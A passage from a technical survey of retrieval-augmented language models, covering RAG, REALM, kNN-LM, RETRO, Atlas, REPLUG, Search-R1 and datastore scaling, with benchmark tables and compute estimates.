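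After the beginning of each title, though, the passages' shares evened out, as if BART no longer depended on any particular one. To check this, Lewis and colleagues gave BART the beginning of the clue without any passages, and it completed both titles correctly. The passages apparently prompted BART to start each title, and its own weights supplied the rest.

### Choosing the words

RAG-Token can turn these probabilities into text with ordinary beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial outputs and extends each of them. Beam search needs a single probability distribution over the next token at each step, and RAG-Token's averaging produces one.

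RAG-Sequence requires more work because it scores complete outputs. It runs a separate beam search for each passage and collects all the candidates. If a candidate found with passage A is missing from the results for passage B, the program runs an extra pass through BART to find its probability given B. Lewis and colleagues call this "thorough decoding". Their "fast decoding" skips the extra pass and counts the missing probability as zero. Suppose a candidate has a probability of 0.5 given A and 0.1 given B, but the search with B missed it. With the retrieval weights from the example above, thorough decoding scores it at 0.34 and fast decoding at 0.30.

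For question answering, where outputs are short, Lewis and colleagues used thorough decoding with 50 passages for RAG-Sequence, and 15 passages for RAG-Token. RAG-Sequence's answers kept improving with more passages, while RAG-Token did best with ten. On tasks with longer outputs, both versions used ten passages, and RAG-Sequence used fast decoding.

### Question answering

The table gives exact-match scores on the test sets. The DPR rows come from Karpukhin and colleagues, who also tried adding BM25's scores to DPR's.

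| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 40.4 | – | 40.7 | 46.8 |
| DPR with extracting reader | 41.5 | 56.8 | 42.4 | 49.4 |
| DPR and BM25 with extracting reader | 38.8 | 57.9 | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| RAG-Token | 44.1 | 55.2 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 56.8 | 45.2 | 52.2 |

RAG has the best score on every set except TriviaQA. Its four-point lead over REALM on Natural Questions doesn't establish that its design is better, because RAG also had a retriever trained on labelled passages, had a larger network to produce the answers, and used 50 passages, compared with REALM's five. REALM later reached 44.8 with better training and more passages.

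RAG is more directly comparable to DPR, since both start from the same kind of retriever. DPR's reader has to copy its answer from a passage, while RAG's generator, BART, can write any answer. On Natural Questions, RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. An extractive reader would have scored zero on these. BART may have produced some of the answers from clues in the passages or from information stored in its weights.

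Some of that recall may come from the training questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 Natural Questions test questions by hand and found that 32.5% were rewordings of a training question. Other test questions were new, but their answers also occurred in training. The next table splits the Natural Questions scores by type of overlap.

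| System | All questions | Question in training data | Only the answer in training data | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B, no retrieval | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, no retrieval | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART without retrieval did no better than a program that looks up the nearest training question and repeats its answer. With retrieval, its score on entirely new questions rose from 0.8 to 24.8, so retrieval accounts for nearly all of RAG's ability to answer them. But 24.8 is far below RAG's overall score of 44.5. RAG's advantage over DPR on new questions also doesn't extend to TriviaQA, where DPR led by 31.6 to 29.2, or to WebQuestions, where DPR led by 22.2 to 21.1.

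### Writing and fact-checking

REALM can't write a clue or a full sentence, so on these tasks Lewis and colleagues compared RAG with BART alone. They showed people 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!* clues, with one clue in each pair written by RAG and the other by BART.

| Judgment | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAG-Token better | 42.7% |
| BART better | 7.1% |
| Both good | 11.7% |
| Both poor | 17.7% |
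| No majority | 20.8% |

(In the paper's text, both clues were factual in 17% of cases, which doesn't match its table.) The judges also found RAG's clue more specific in 37.4% of pairs and BART's in 16.8%. For example, BART's clue for "Washington" was that the state has the most counties in the country, which is false, while RAG-Token's was that it is the only state named after a president. The judges compared two clues, so these figures don't show how often RAG's clues were wrong, although both were poor in more than a sixth of the pairs.

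RAG's clues were also less repetitive than BART's. The share of three-word sequences that were distinct was 53.8% for RAG-Sequence, 46.8% for RAG-Token and 32.4% for BART, compared with 90.0% for clues written by people.

On MS-MARCO, a set of search questions with full-sentence answers, RAG-Sequence beat BART by 2.6 points on each of two measures of word overlap with the reference answer. RAG-Token was about level with BART on one of these measures, scoring 41.5 to BART's 41.6. On *Jeopardy!* clues, which often combine two facts, RAG-Token scored higher than RAG-Sequence. One would expect this pattern from the two formulas.

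FEVER is a fact-checking test in which a system decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. RAG treats the verdict as a single output token, so its two versions give identical results. It classified 72.5% of claims correctly, compared with 64.0% for BART and 76.8% for the best system of the time, which was trained on labelled evidence. With only "supports" and "refutes" as options, RAG scored 89.5%, and a model given the correct evidence sentence scored 92.2%. RAG retrieved its evidence without training on FEVER's evidence labels. Its top passage came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence in 71% of cases, and at least one of its top ten passages did in 90%.

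### What training the retriever adds

Lewis and colleagues tested the retriever's contribution by freezing the query encoder and training only BART in one version, and by replacing DPR with BM25 in another. The scores are for RAG-Sequence on the development set.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | *Jeopardy!* clues (Q-BLEU-1) | FEVER, three verdicts | FEVER, two verdicts |
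|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.8 | 44.1 | 36.6 | 19.5 | 75.1 | 91.6 |
| DPR, frozen | 41.2 | 52.1 | 41.8 | 19.6 | 72.9 | 89.4 |
| DPR, query encoder trained | 44.0 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 21.5 | 74.5 | 90.6 |

On Natural Questions, replacing BM25 with a frozen DPR retriever raises RAG-Sequence's score by 9.4 points, and training the query encoder adds another 2.8. So most of the improvement comes from DPR as it was before RAG's training. Training the query encoder helps RAG-Token more, raising its score from 37.8 to 43.5.

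BM25 performed best on FEVER. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the claims, which centre on named people and things, so matching words finds the right article. Training the query encoder improved the dense retriever's results, but BM25 still did better.

Whether joint training is worthwhile depends on what labels are available. Lawton and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the comparison with newer generators of 7 to 8 billion weights. On PopQA, a set of questions about named people and things, average exact match rose from 12.6 with no training to 32.1 after training only the generator. Training the query side as well, separately and with labelled passages, raised it to 40.6. RAG-Token's joint training reached 41.6 without any labels, but took 8.0 hours instead of 3.2. On HotpotQA, training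 only the generator gave 28.4, training both parts separately gave 29.3, and joint training gave 29.5. Joint training therefore mainly saves the work of labelling passages. Lawton and colleagues used small batches of eight for the separate training, and larger batches might have put separate training ahead.

### The three designs compared

| | kNN-LM | REALM | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry in the store | A context vector and the token that came next | A passage of up to 288 word pieces and its vector | A passage of 100 words and its vector |
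| What the training signal reaches | Nothing, since the network is already finished | Both encoders and the reader in pre-training; the query encoder and reader when training on questions | The query encoder and the generator |
| Form of an answer | Written token by token | Copied from a passage | Written token by token |
| What a user can trace | Each neighbour's exact share of a token's probability | The passage that contains the answer | The retrieved passages and their weights |
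| Work for each answer | A search and a run of the network for every token | One search, then one run of the reader per passage | One search, then a run of the generator per passage for every token |

A kNN-LM retrieves only single tokens from its store, while REALM and RAG retrieve passages of text for the network to read. Guu and colleagues thought that retrieving only tokens made kNN-LM hard to use for tasks other than language modelling. To answer questions or label claims, its store would need entries whose values are answers or labels, which ordinary text doesn't supply. A passage of plain text can serve any task, because the reader or generator turns it into the output the task needs. With one vector per passage, RAG's index of all of Wikipedia took about 100 gigabytes of memory, or 36 after compression.

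Like RAG, REALM freezes its passage encoder once it starts training on questions. Before that, REALM's encoder learns by predicting hidden words, while RAG's learns from labelled passages. kNN-LM uses no retrieval training.

REALM copies its answers from retrieved passages, so it can't make up a name that isn't in one of them. RAG generates its answers, so it lacks this guarantee, but it can write sentences, combine passages and answer when the search fails. A kNN-LM also generates text freely, and it can produce any token to which its network assigns a high probability, even if no retrieved neighbour supports it.

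The three systems differ in how well a user can trace an answer to its source. RAG can always show which passages it retrieved, but not whether BART used them. BART completed the Hemingway titles without the passages, and RAG answered some questions whose answers were in none of the retrieved passages. Even a high weight on a passage doesn't prove that BART used it. These results don't support the claim Douwe Kiela, one of RAG's creators, made in a 2023 interview, Snorkel AI's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG)*, that such models give "attribution guarantees" because one can point to where an answer came from. REALM's answers are easier to check, because a user can read the copied words in their context. kNN-LM's predictions can be traced most exactly, but only in part. In the invented "Carmen" example, the neighbours supplied 0.19 of the final probability of 0.32, and nobody can trace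 the other 0.13, which came from the network's weights.

**Computation.** A kNN-LM spends most of its time searching. He et al. found that retrieval made it about 27 times slower on legal text. RAG's search is fast by comparison, since it needs only one search per question and DPR's index could handle 995 questions per second on one server. RAG's heavy computation comes after the search. With 15 passages, RAG-Token runs BART 15 times for every token it writes, and with 50 passages, RAG-Sequence writes 50 sets of candidates and then rescores them. A graphics card can do much of this in parallel. REALM's reader needs only five runs for a whole answer, because it picks out a stretch of text instead of writing one token at a time.

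### What "RAG" came to mean

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" is now used more often in its wider sense than in its original one, as Hongyu Cao and colleagues observe. A 2025 glossary definition from NIST, the US standards institute, requires only that the system find relevant information in a knowledge base and give it to the model in context, with no mention of a trained retriever or averaging over passages.

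Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, describe the usual steps in a RAG system. The system cuts documents into chunks, embeds them, searches for the best matches, often re-ranks these with a slower and more accurate model, and puts the top few into the generator's input. Lewis and colleagues' model also divides documents into passages and computes their vectors in advance. The re-ranker is a later addition, and Lewis and colleagues had presented not needing one as an advantage of RAG.

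Most later systems stopped training the retriever and generator together. Contextual AI, Kiela's company, describes a typical system as a frozen embedding model, a vector database and a "black-box" language model joined by prompting. The company sells an alternative, but its description is generally accurate. Many developers use a language model through a service that doesn't expose its weights, so they can't send a training signal back through it to the query encoder.

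Kiela said in the interview that "what people call RAG now is almost a baseline" in the original paper, and that training at least the query encoder does much better. That baseline kept the retriever frozen, which lowered scores on Natural Questions by 2.8 points for RAG-Sequence and 5.7 for RAG-Token. Lewis and colleagues still trained BART on the task, so more of the baseline was trained than in many systems now called RAG.

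Later systems have also mostly dropped the averaging over passages. They usually place all the passages in one prompt, and the generator processes them together, so it can connect a fact in one passage with a fact in another. RAG-Token could combine passages only by averaging predictions, each of which BART made from a single passage. The single prompt is simpler, but it doesn't produce the separate weight for each passage that let Lewis and colleagues see which one BART drew on for "Sun".

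## How is retrieval connected to language models now?

Developers have settled on putting retrieved passages in the prompt of a frozen model. In many newer systems, the model also decides when to search and writes the queries. Researchers had earlier tried connecting retrieval more closely to the model, sometimes by adding new layers to the network.

### Reading many passages together

A network that reads all the passages as one long input can combine them more freely than RAG could, but every token in a Transformer's input attends to every other, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced a compromise called Fusion-in-Decoder. It uses T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The encoder processes each passage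 separately, along with the question. The model then joins the resulting vectors into one sequence, and the decoder attends to all of them as it writes each token.

Izacard and Grave used 100 passages of up to 250 tokens each. Joining them into one input of up to 25,000 tokens would require up to 625 million pairwise comparisons in each attention step. Processing each passage separately requires at most 100 × 250² = 6.25 million comparisons, a hundredth as many.

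With 770 million weights and DPR's passages, Fusion-in-Decoder scored 51.4 on Natural Questions, compared with 44.5 for RAG. Its accuracy kept rising between 10 and 100 passages, while most readers that extract answers did best with 10 to 20. However, the model has to be trained with many passages to use them well. When a smaller version was given 100 passages per question on the development set, it scored 46.5 after training with 100 passages but 37.8 after training with five. Another 1,000 training steps with 100 passages raised the lower score to 45.0.

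Sachan and colleagues later trained a retriever together with a reader of this kind. But GPT-style models have only a decoder, so they need extra layers to take in separately encoded passages.

### RETRO: retrieval inside the network

In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues added such layers to a next-token model and called the result RETRO. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens and searches once per chunk. The search compares averaged BERT vectors and returns similar chunks from the store, each with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. A small encoder turns these neighbours into vectors.

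The main network reads the neighbours' vectors in every third layer from the sixth onwards, through a step called chunked cross-attention. For a token with vector h and neighbour vectors y₁, y₂ and so on, this step computes

aⱼ = exp( Kyⱼ · Qh ) / Σ exp( Kyᵢ · Qh ), output = Σ aⱼ · Vyⱼ

K, Q and V are tables of trained weights. The weights aⱼ are largest for the neighbour tokens that best match h, and the network adds the output to h. With two neighbours of 128 tokens each, every token can use 256 vectors. The search for neighbours uses the preceding chunk because the current one is still incomplete, so the first chunk has no neighbours.

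Storing one vector per chunk saves space. Borgeaud and colleagues report that the index for Wikipedia takes 215 gigabytes, compared with 15 terabytes for a kNN-LM store of the same text. They also kept BERT frozen, so they could run all the searches before training and save the results with the data. This let them use a store of 1.75 trillion tokens at test time.

RETRO had 7.5 billion weights and predicted text better than Jurassic-1, which had 178 billion, on most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of test text. On Natural Questions it scored 45.5, below Fusion-in-Decoder, which had about a tenth as many weights. On WikiText-103, the full store lowered perplexity to 3.92, but Borgeaud and colleagues attribute this partly to test text that their filter had failed to remove from the store. With only Wikipedia in the store, perplexity was 18.97, compared with 19.54 for their own implementation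 of kNN-LM and 22.96 without retrieval.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, trained a RETRO model of about 425 million weights to investigate where the gains from retrieval came from. They sorted the test tokens by how many consecutive tokens, counting back from each one, also appeared in a retrieved neighbour. Retrieval slightly worsened predictions on average for tokens with no overlap, so nearly all the improvement came from overlapping tokens. Once five tokens in a row matched, the loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) also reports that the gains tracked shared wording more closely than shared meaning.

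Norlund and colleagues concluded that RETRO mostly copies from the text it retrieves. This weakens the claim that it combines that text with its own knowledge in sophisticated ways, but copying isn't always a fault. If a retrieved passage supplies a name the model doesn't know, that name also counts as an overlapping token. The version they trained was also small and used about 2.5% as much training data as the original.

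Lower perplexity was again a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, trained RETRO and ordinary GPT models on the same data for the same number of steps. At 1.5 billion weights, RETRO lowered perplexity from 10.18 to 8.10 but raised average accuracy on nine language tasks only from 54.3% to 55.0%. The accuracy gain was between 0.4 and 0.7 points at all four sizes they tested, and training with retrieval took about 25% more GPU time. RETRO's generated text was, however, less repetitive.

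Their results on Natural Questions suggest that the prompt is a good place for retrieved text. RETRO scored 40.9 when all the passages went through its encoder. Moving the best passage to the ordinary prompt and leaving the rest in the encoder raised the score by 13.2 points, to 54.1. An ordinary GPT model, pre-trained without retrieval but fine-tuned with passages in its prompt, reached 50.9, only 3.2 points lower.

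The same group later scaled RETRO up to 48 billion weights, but few others adopted the design. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, attributed this to the network changes and extra training it required.

### Atlas: joint training again

RETRO's retriever never learned from the language model. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, went back to training the two together, using a Fusion-in-Decoder model with up to 11 billion weights. They compared four losses for the retriever and chose Perplexity Distillation. For each retrieved passage dₖ, the language model computes the probability of the correct output a given the question q and that passage alone. Dividing by the total gives a target:

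target(dₖ) = p(a | dₖ, q) / Σ p(a | dᵢ, q)

Training then moves the retriever's probabilities towards the target by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. In the invented REALM example, the three passages had retrieval probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the probabilities of the right answer given each passage were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The last three numbers add up to 1, so they are the target without rescaling. The push on each passage's score is the target minus the retrieval probability, or −0.4, +0.5 and −0.1, which is close to REALM's −0.34, +0.47 and −0.14.

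The two methods differ more as training continues. REALM keeps raising the best passage's score as long as that passage beats the average, so the passage's retrieval probability approaches 1. In this example, Perplexity Distillation stops raising that probability at 0.8.

Izacard and colleagues tested how much the retriever contributes to question answering, fact-checking and conversation. They fine-tuned on 64 or 1,024 examples and averaged the scores over the three tasks.

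| Pre-training | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No joint pre-training | 30.0 | 34.9 |
| With retrieval, retriever fixed | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| With retrieval, retriever trained | 45.7 | 51.0 |

Most of the gain came from teaching the language model to use retrieved passages. Training the retriever during pre-training added 3.5 points when there were few examples, but nothing when there were more.

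With 64 examples, the largest Atlas model scored 42.4 on Natural Questions, almost three points above PaLM, which has about 50 times as many weights. Keeping the index current added about 30% to the compute used for pre-training. This figure assumes 37 million passages and an update every 1,000 steps, and the added compute rises in proportion to the number of passages. By the same formula, keeping RETRO's 28 billion chunks current would take more than 200 times as much compute as the training itself.

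### Passages in the prompt

In the simplest approach, Ram and colleagues put one retrieved passage in front of the text and left the language model unchanged. Every four tokens, their program searched with the last 32 tokens and replaced the passage. BM25 worked better than three dense retrievers not adapted to the task.

With BM25, a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights reached a perplexity of 21.5 on WikiText-103, slightly better than the 22.0 reached by a 762-million-weight model without retrieval. The gain was smaller for a stronger model that had already trained on Wikipedia. Perplexity fell from 6.3 to 6.1 for the LLaMA model with 33 billion weights. Frequent searching also takes a lot of computation, because the network must reprocess the text after the retrieved passage whenever that passage changes.

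*REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) was designed to use more passages than would fit in the short prompts of the time. It runs the frozen model once with each passage and averages the predictions, weighted by the passages' similarity to the input. RAG-Token uses the same average but requires training. With ten passages, REPLUG needs ten runs per token. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, REPLUG raised the score of OpenAI's Codex from 68.3 to 71.4.

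Shi and colleagues also trained a retriever with a loss much like Perplexity Distillation. GPT-3 Curie, another closed model, scored each passage by how much it helped predict the actual continuation. They didn't need access to Curie's weights, but they had to re-embed 36 million passages every 3,000 steps. The trained retriever raised Codex's score by another 0.4 points, to 71.8.

Simply putting retrieved passages in a prompt can also lower accuracy. When Boxin Wang and colleagues gave ordinary GPT models the neighbours that RETRO had retrieved, accuracy on the nine language tasks fell to about 24.5%, probably because much of the text was irrelevant. Training on written instructions helped the models use passages better, raising the Natural Questions score of GPT with retrieved passages from 24.4 to 29.8 without fine-tuning on that dataset. Pre-training with retrieval raised the score only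 to 25.9.

### Why the frozen pipeline won

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes placing passages in the prompt as the default. This design became the default more for its practical advantages than for its accuracy. In controlled comparisons, RETRO with its best passage in the prompt beat GPT, and Atlas benefited from pre-training with retrieval.

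Developers couldn't change the weights of many of the strongest models. Codex scored 68.3 on MMLU without retrieval, while Shi and colleagues list Atlas at 47.9. Adding search to the stronger closed model was therefore more useful than training a smaller open one to search well. REPLUG's averaging requires the model's token probabilities, which a service may not provide, but adding retrieved passages to the prompt requires only text.

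Developers can also replace one part of a frozen pipeline without retraining the others. For instance, they can switch to a newer language model while keeping the same index, or add BM25 to a dense retriever and merge the two rankings, which Tang and colleagues call a robust default. A new embedding model requires re-embedding the store, but only once. Joint training requires re-embedding it repeatedly, unless the passage encoder is frozen, as in RAG.

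### Letting the model direct the search

A fixed pipeline usually searches once, with the user's question as the query. This works poorly when the right query depends on an earlier result. To find out which *Stargate SG-1* actor also appeared in *Twin Peaks*, a person might look up the cast and then check each actor's other work.

Tang and colleagues distinguish systems by who controls the steps. In a pipeline, the designer fixes the steps in advance, even if they include several rounds of searching. In what they call agentic retrieval, the model decides as it goes along whether to search again and what to search for. Early versions relied on prompts that told the model to alternate between reasoning and searching, or on examples of good searches for it to imitate. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that such examples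 are hard to collect in large numbers.

Reinforcement learning can train a model to search without examples of reasoning to imitate. The model makes many attempts at a question, and training makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The model writes out its reasoning and marks any search query. The program runs the query, adds the top three passages to the text, and lets the model continue until it answers or reaches the step limit. *ReSearch*, from the same month, also trained search without such examples.

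One common training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of five attempts are correct, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Every token the model wrote in a correct attempt gets +1.22, which makes it more likely, and every token in a wrong attempt gets −0.82. Jin and colleagues left out the retrieved tokens, because the model shouldn't learn to write them. With this precaution, the average score of a 7-billion-weight model on seven question sets was 43.1, compared with 34.3 without it. (They used PPO for this test, a related method in which another network estimates the expected reward.)

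The same model scored 30.4 with a single search and no training, and 27.6 after training to reason without searching. Comparing Search-R1 with the single-search system exaggerates the value of repeated searching, because that system had no training on the questions. It is more convincing that Search-R1 gained most on questions that require several steps. Among question sets it hadn't trained on, it gained 5.3 and 6.5 points over the single-search system on two sets of mostly single-fact questions, and between 13.8 and 22.4 points on three sets that require several steps.

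Fusion-in-Decoder, an older design, can still do better than newer ones on simple questions. It scored 51.4 on Natural Questions, compared with 48.0 for Search-R1, and had about a ninth as many weights. However, it was trained on that dataset alone and was given 100 passages per question.

### How the reward compares with REALM's signal

REALM and Search-R1 both learn from the final answer, without labels for useful passages, but they train different parts. REALM adjusts the embeddings used to score passages. Search-R1 keeps the retriever and index fixed and trains the language model that writes the queries, so it never has to rebuild the index and can use any search engine that accepts text.

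REALM's training signal is more precise than Search-R1's because each candidate passage gets its own update. In Search-R1, attempts at a question can differ in their reasoning, queries and number of searches, but all the tokens in an attempt share one reward. A search that found the right passage is therefore penalized if the model then misread it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, worked out when GRPO rewards finding evidence. Suppose that a share h of n attempts retrieved a passage containing the answer. Let Δ be the share of these attempts that were correct minus the share of the other attempts that were correct, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

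total advantage of attempts that found the evidence = n · h · (1 − h) · Δ / σ

For example, suppose three of five attempts find the evidence, and two of those three are correct. If one of the other two attempts is correct from memory, Δ is 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17, and the attempts that found the evidence have a total advantage of +0.41. If both of the other attempts are correct from memory, Δ is −0.33 and the total is −1, so training discourages the attempts that found the evidence, as a group.

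REALM's update has the same form. Summing r(z) over any group of passages gives h · (1 − h) · Δ / p(y | x), where h is the group's total retrieval probability and Δ is the difference the group makes to the probability of the right answer. For passage B in the earlier example, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.31 = 0.47, as before. Both signals disappear when retrieval makes no difference to the answer. Hiding names and dates made such cases rarer in REALM's training. Search-R1's training questions come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and a modern model may already know many of the answers.

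Liu and colleagues found signs of this problem in a 3-billion-weight model. Training with Search-R1's method raised its average exact-match score from 14.0 to 37.4. But on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require two or more steps, the share of correct answers that appeared anywhere in the retrieved text fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. The model became more accurate but relied more on its weights. An answer can appear in a text that doesn't support it, so the true shares of supported answers may be lower.

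Their remedy changes each token's credit by at most 10%. When the model finds the evidence but answers wrongly, the remedy reduces the penalty on the successful search and increases the penalty on the answer. It also gives slightly less credit to a correct answer from memory when the store contained the evidence. Averaged over seven question sets, the small model's score rose from 37.4 to 43.1, and the share of its correct answers that were supported rose from 76.9% to 93.4%. A model with 30 billion weights improved from 46.3 to 52.6. GiGPO, another method that gives finer credit, scored 42.1 with the small model. Much of the improvement may therefore not depend on this remedy.

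Other researchers have made similar changes to Search-R1's method, which *HindSearch* (2026) describes as a common starting point. *QREF* (2026) rewards a rewritten query for finding more of the needed evidence than the original. *LOTAPO* (2026) estimates how much each turn contributed to the final answer, and *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compares what different attempts retrieved at the same search step. The reward for the final answer can also vary. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), one earlier test on a model with 7 billion weights found that giving partial credit for words shared with the correct answer worked better than requiring an exact match, though the test used only one training run.

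Repeated searching takes time and computation. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, one training step covers 512 questions with five attempts each, or 2,560 attempts of up to five turns. When the finished system runs, each additional search adds a delay and more text for the model to process. Jin and colleagues found that their model searched more often as training went on. A reward based only on the answer does nothing to discourage extra searches. Tang and colleagues suggest that a fixed pipeline may be more efficient and reliable for simple questions.

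### Do long context windows make retrieval unnecessary?

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. If a whole collection fits in the window, the model can read all of it without relying on a search that might miss the right passage. This also avoids splitting documents into chunks, which can separate a sentence from the text that explains it. Leaving out retrieval is therefore often reasonable for a single contract or a short manual.

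Larger collections don't fit in the model's context window. Wikipedia's 4 billion tokens would fill a window of one million tokens 4,000 times. The amount of computation also rises quickly with length. With ordinary attention, a prompt of a million tokens requires 40,000 times as many comparisons between tokens as one of 5,000, and the rest of the network does 200 times as much work. When many questions share a document, a service can save some of this computation by reusing earlier results, but it still has to process the document once and store those results.

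Accuracy is harder to compare. Tang and colleagues argue that models don't make full use of long inputs and tend to overlook material in the middle. The same problem affects retrieval systems that put many passages in the prompt, which is one reason to re-rank or shorten the results first. Earlier designs varied in how much text they could use. Fusion-in-Decoder improved with up to 100 passages, while RETRO's predictions got worse beyond about 40 neighbours. The usual question-answering tests don't resolve the question because, as Tang and colleagues note, they don't vary context length.

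Some systems use long inputs to improve retrieval. In late chunking, an encoder reads a whole document before the program splits it into chunks, so each chunk's embedding reflects the text around it. Search agents also benefit from long context windows, because the results of each search stay in the prompt while the model decides what to look for next.

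## How much pretraining can an external store replace?

Developers can put text into a model's training data, its external store, or both. In the original kNN-LM experiments, putting a large collection of text in the store gave better predictions than training on all of it. Three later studies, which all put the retrieved passages in the prompt, tested whether this holds for larger models and for tasks other than predicting text.

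### A store of 1.4 trillion tokens

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a store called MassiveDS. About 83% of it is general web pages, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code and forum posts. RETRO's store was slightly larger, but Borgeaud and colleagues tested only text prediction at that size.

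Comparing stores of different sizes normally requires building an index for each one. Shao and colleagues built a single index, retrieved the 1,000 best passages for each question, and kept each passage at random with probability p. If at least three passages remain, the best three are the ones a search would have found in a random fraction p of the text. Even at p = 1%, at least three remain 99.7% of the time. This let them compare stores ranging from about 14 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens.

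Perplexity fell as the store grew, with no sign of levelling off. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. MedQA is a set of questions from medical exams.

| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 4.09 | 4.06 | 3.50 |
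| Perplexity on scientific papers (lower is better) | 7.18 | 7.08 | 6.57 |

With a store of fewer than 100 billion tokens, this model beat both Llama-2 13B and the newer Llama-3 8B without retrieval on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Pythia-1B with 100 billion stored tokens matched Pythia-12B. On the MMLU exam, scores rose with the size of the store, but never enough for a smaller model to overtake a larger one. On the MedQA exam, only the weaker Llama-2 7B clearly benefited. The Pythia models scored close to chance on both exams, with or without retrieval.

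The Wikipedia column shows how much the results depend on having the right text. On Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, the full store did no better than Wikipedia alone. A random 1% of MassiveDS holds only about 1% of Wikipedia, so larger stores probably do better on this test partly because they contain more of Wikipedia.

The perplexity gains also depend heavily on repeated wording. Shao and colleagues normally removed passages that shared 32 consecutive words with the test text. When they lowered the limit to eight words, much of the gain disappeared, though retrieval still helped. Filtering made little difference on Natural Questions.

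### What a stored token costs

Researchers estimate computation in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. Processing a token takes about two per weight. Training takes another four per weight, because the program must also work out how to change each weight. For a language model with N weights trained on D tokens, and an encoder with M weights that embeds a store of R tokens,

training ≈ 6 · N · D, indexing ≈ 2 · M · R

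Shao and colleagues' encoder had 177 million weights, so indexing a token took about 0.35 billion FLOPs. Training a 7-billion-weight model on the same token would take 42 billion, about 120 times as many. Indexing all of MassiveDS took about as much compute as training that model on 12 billion tokens. In their tests, models with a store outperformed models without one at the same total compute, counting both training and indexing.

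The advantage depends on using a small encoder. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an encoder with 8 billion weights, which takes 16 billion FLOPs per token. Training their 1-billion-weight model took 6 billion FLOPs per token, so storing a token took more compute than training on it.

Shao and colleagues' comparison also leaves out the compute needed to answer questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that embedding the question and reading five long passages adds about 12 trillion FLOPs per question for their 1-billion-weight model. After about 50 million questions, this extra compute would equal what they used to train the model. If retrieval lets a developer use a smaller model, the compute saved on each token offsets some of this.

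### Retrieving text the model has already read

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, used the same 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, papers, Wikipedia and mathematics for training and for the store. They trained five models, then measured how much more training compute each would have needed to score as well on MMLU without retrieval as it did with retrieval.

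To estimate this, they fitted a curve to the scores without retrieval, where C is the training compute in FLOPs:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.69 / ( 1 + exp( −0.80 · log₁₀( C / 2.48×10²² ) ) )

The smallest model scored 48.7% alone and 60.6% with retrieval. Guessing scores 25%, and the assumed maximum is 94%. The curve relating score to pretraining compute reaches 60.6% at 2.98×10²² FLOPs, which is 5.3 times the compute used to pretrain the smallest model.

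| Weights | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 5.64×10²¹ | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 1.90×10²² | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 7.04×10²² | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 1.74×10²³ | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 7.34×10²³ | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 |

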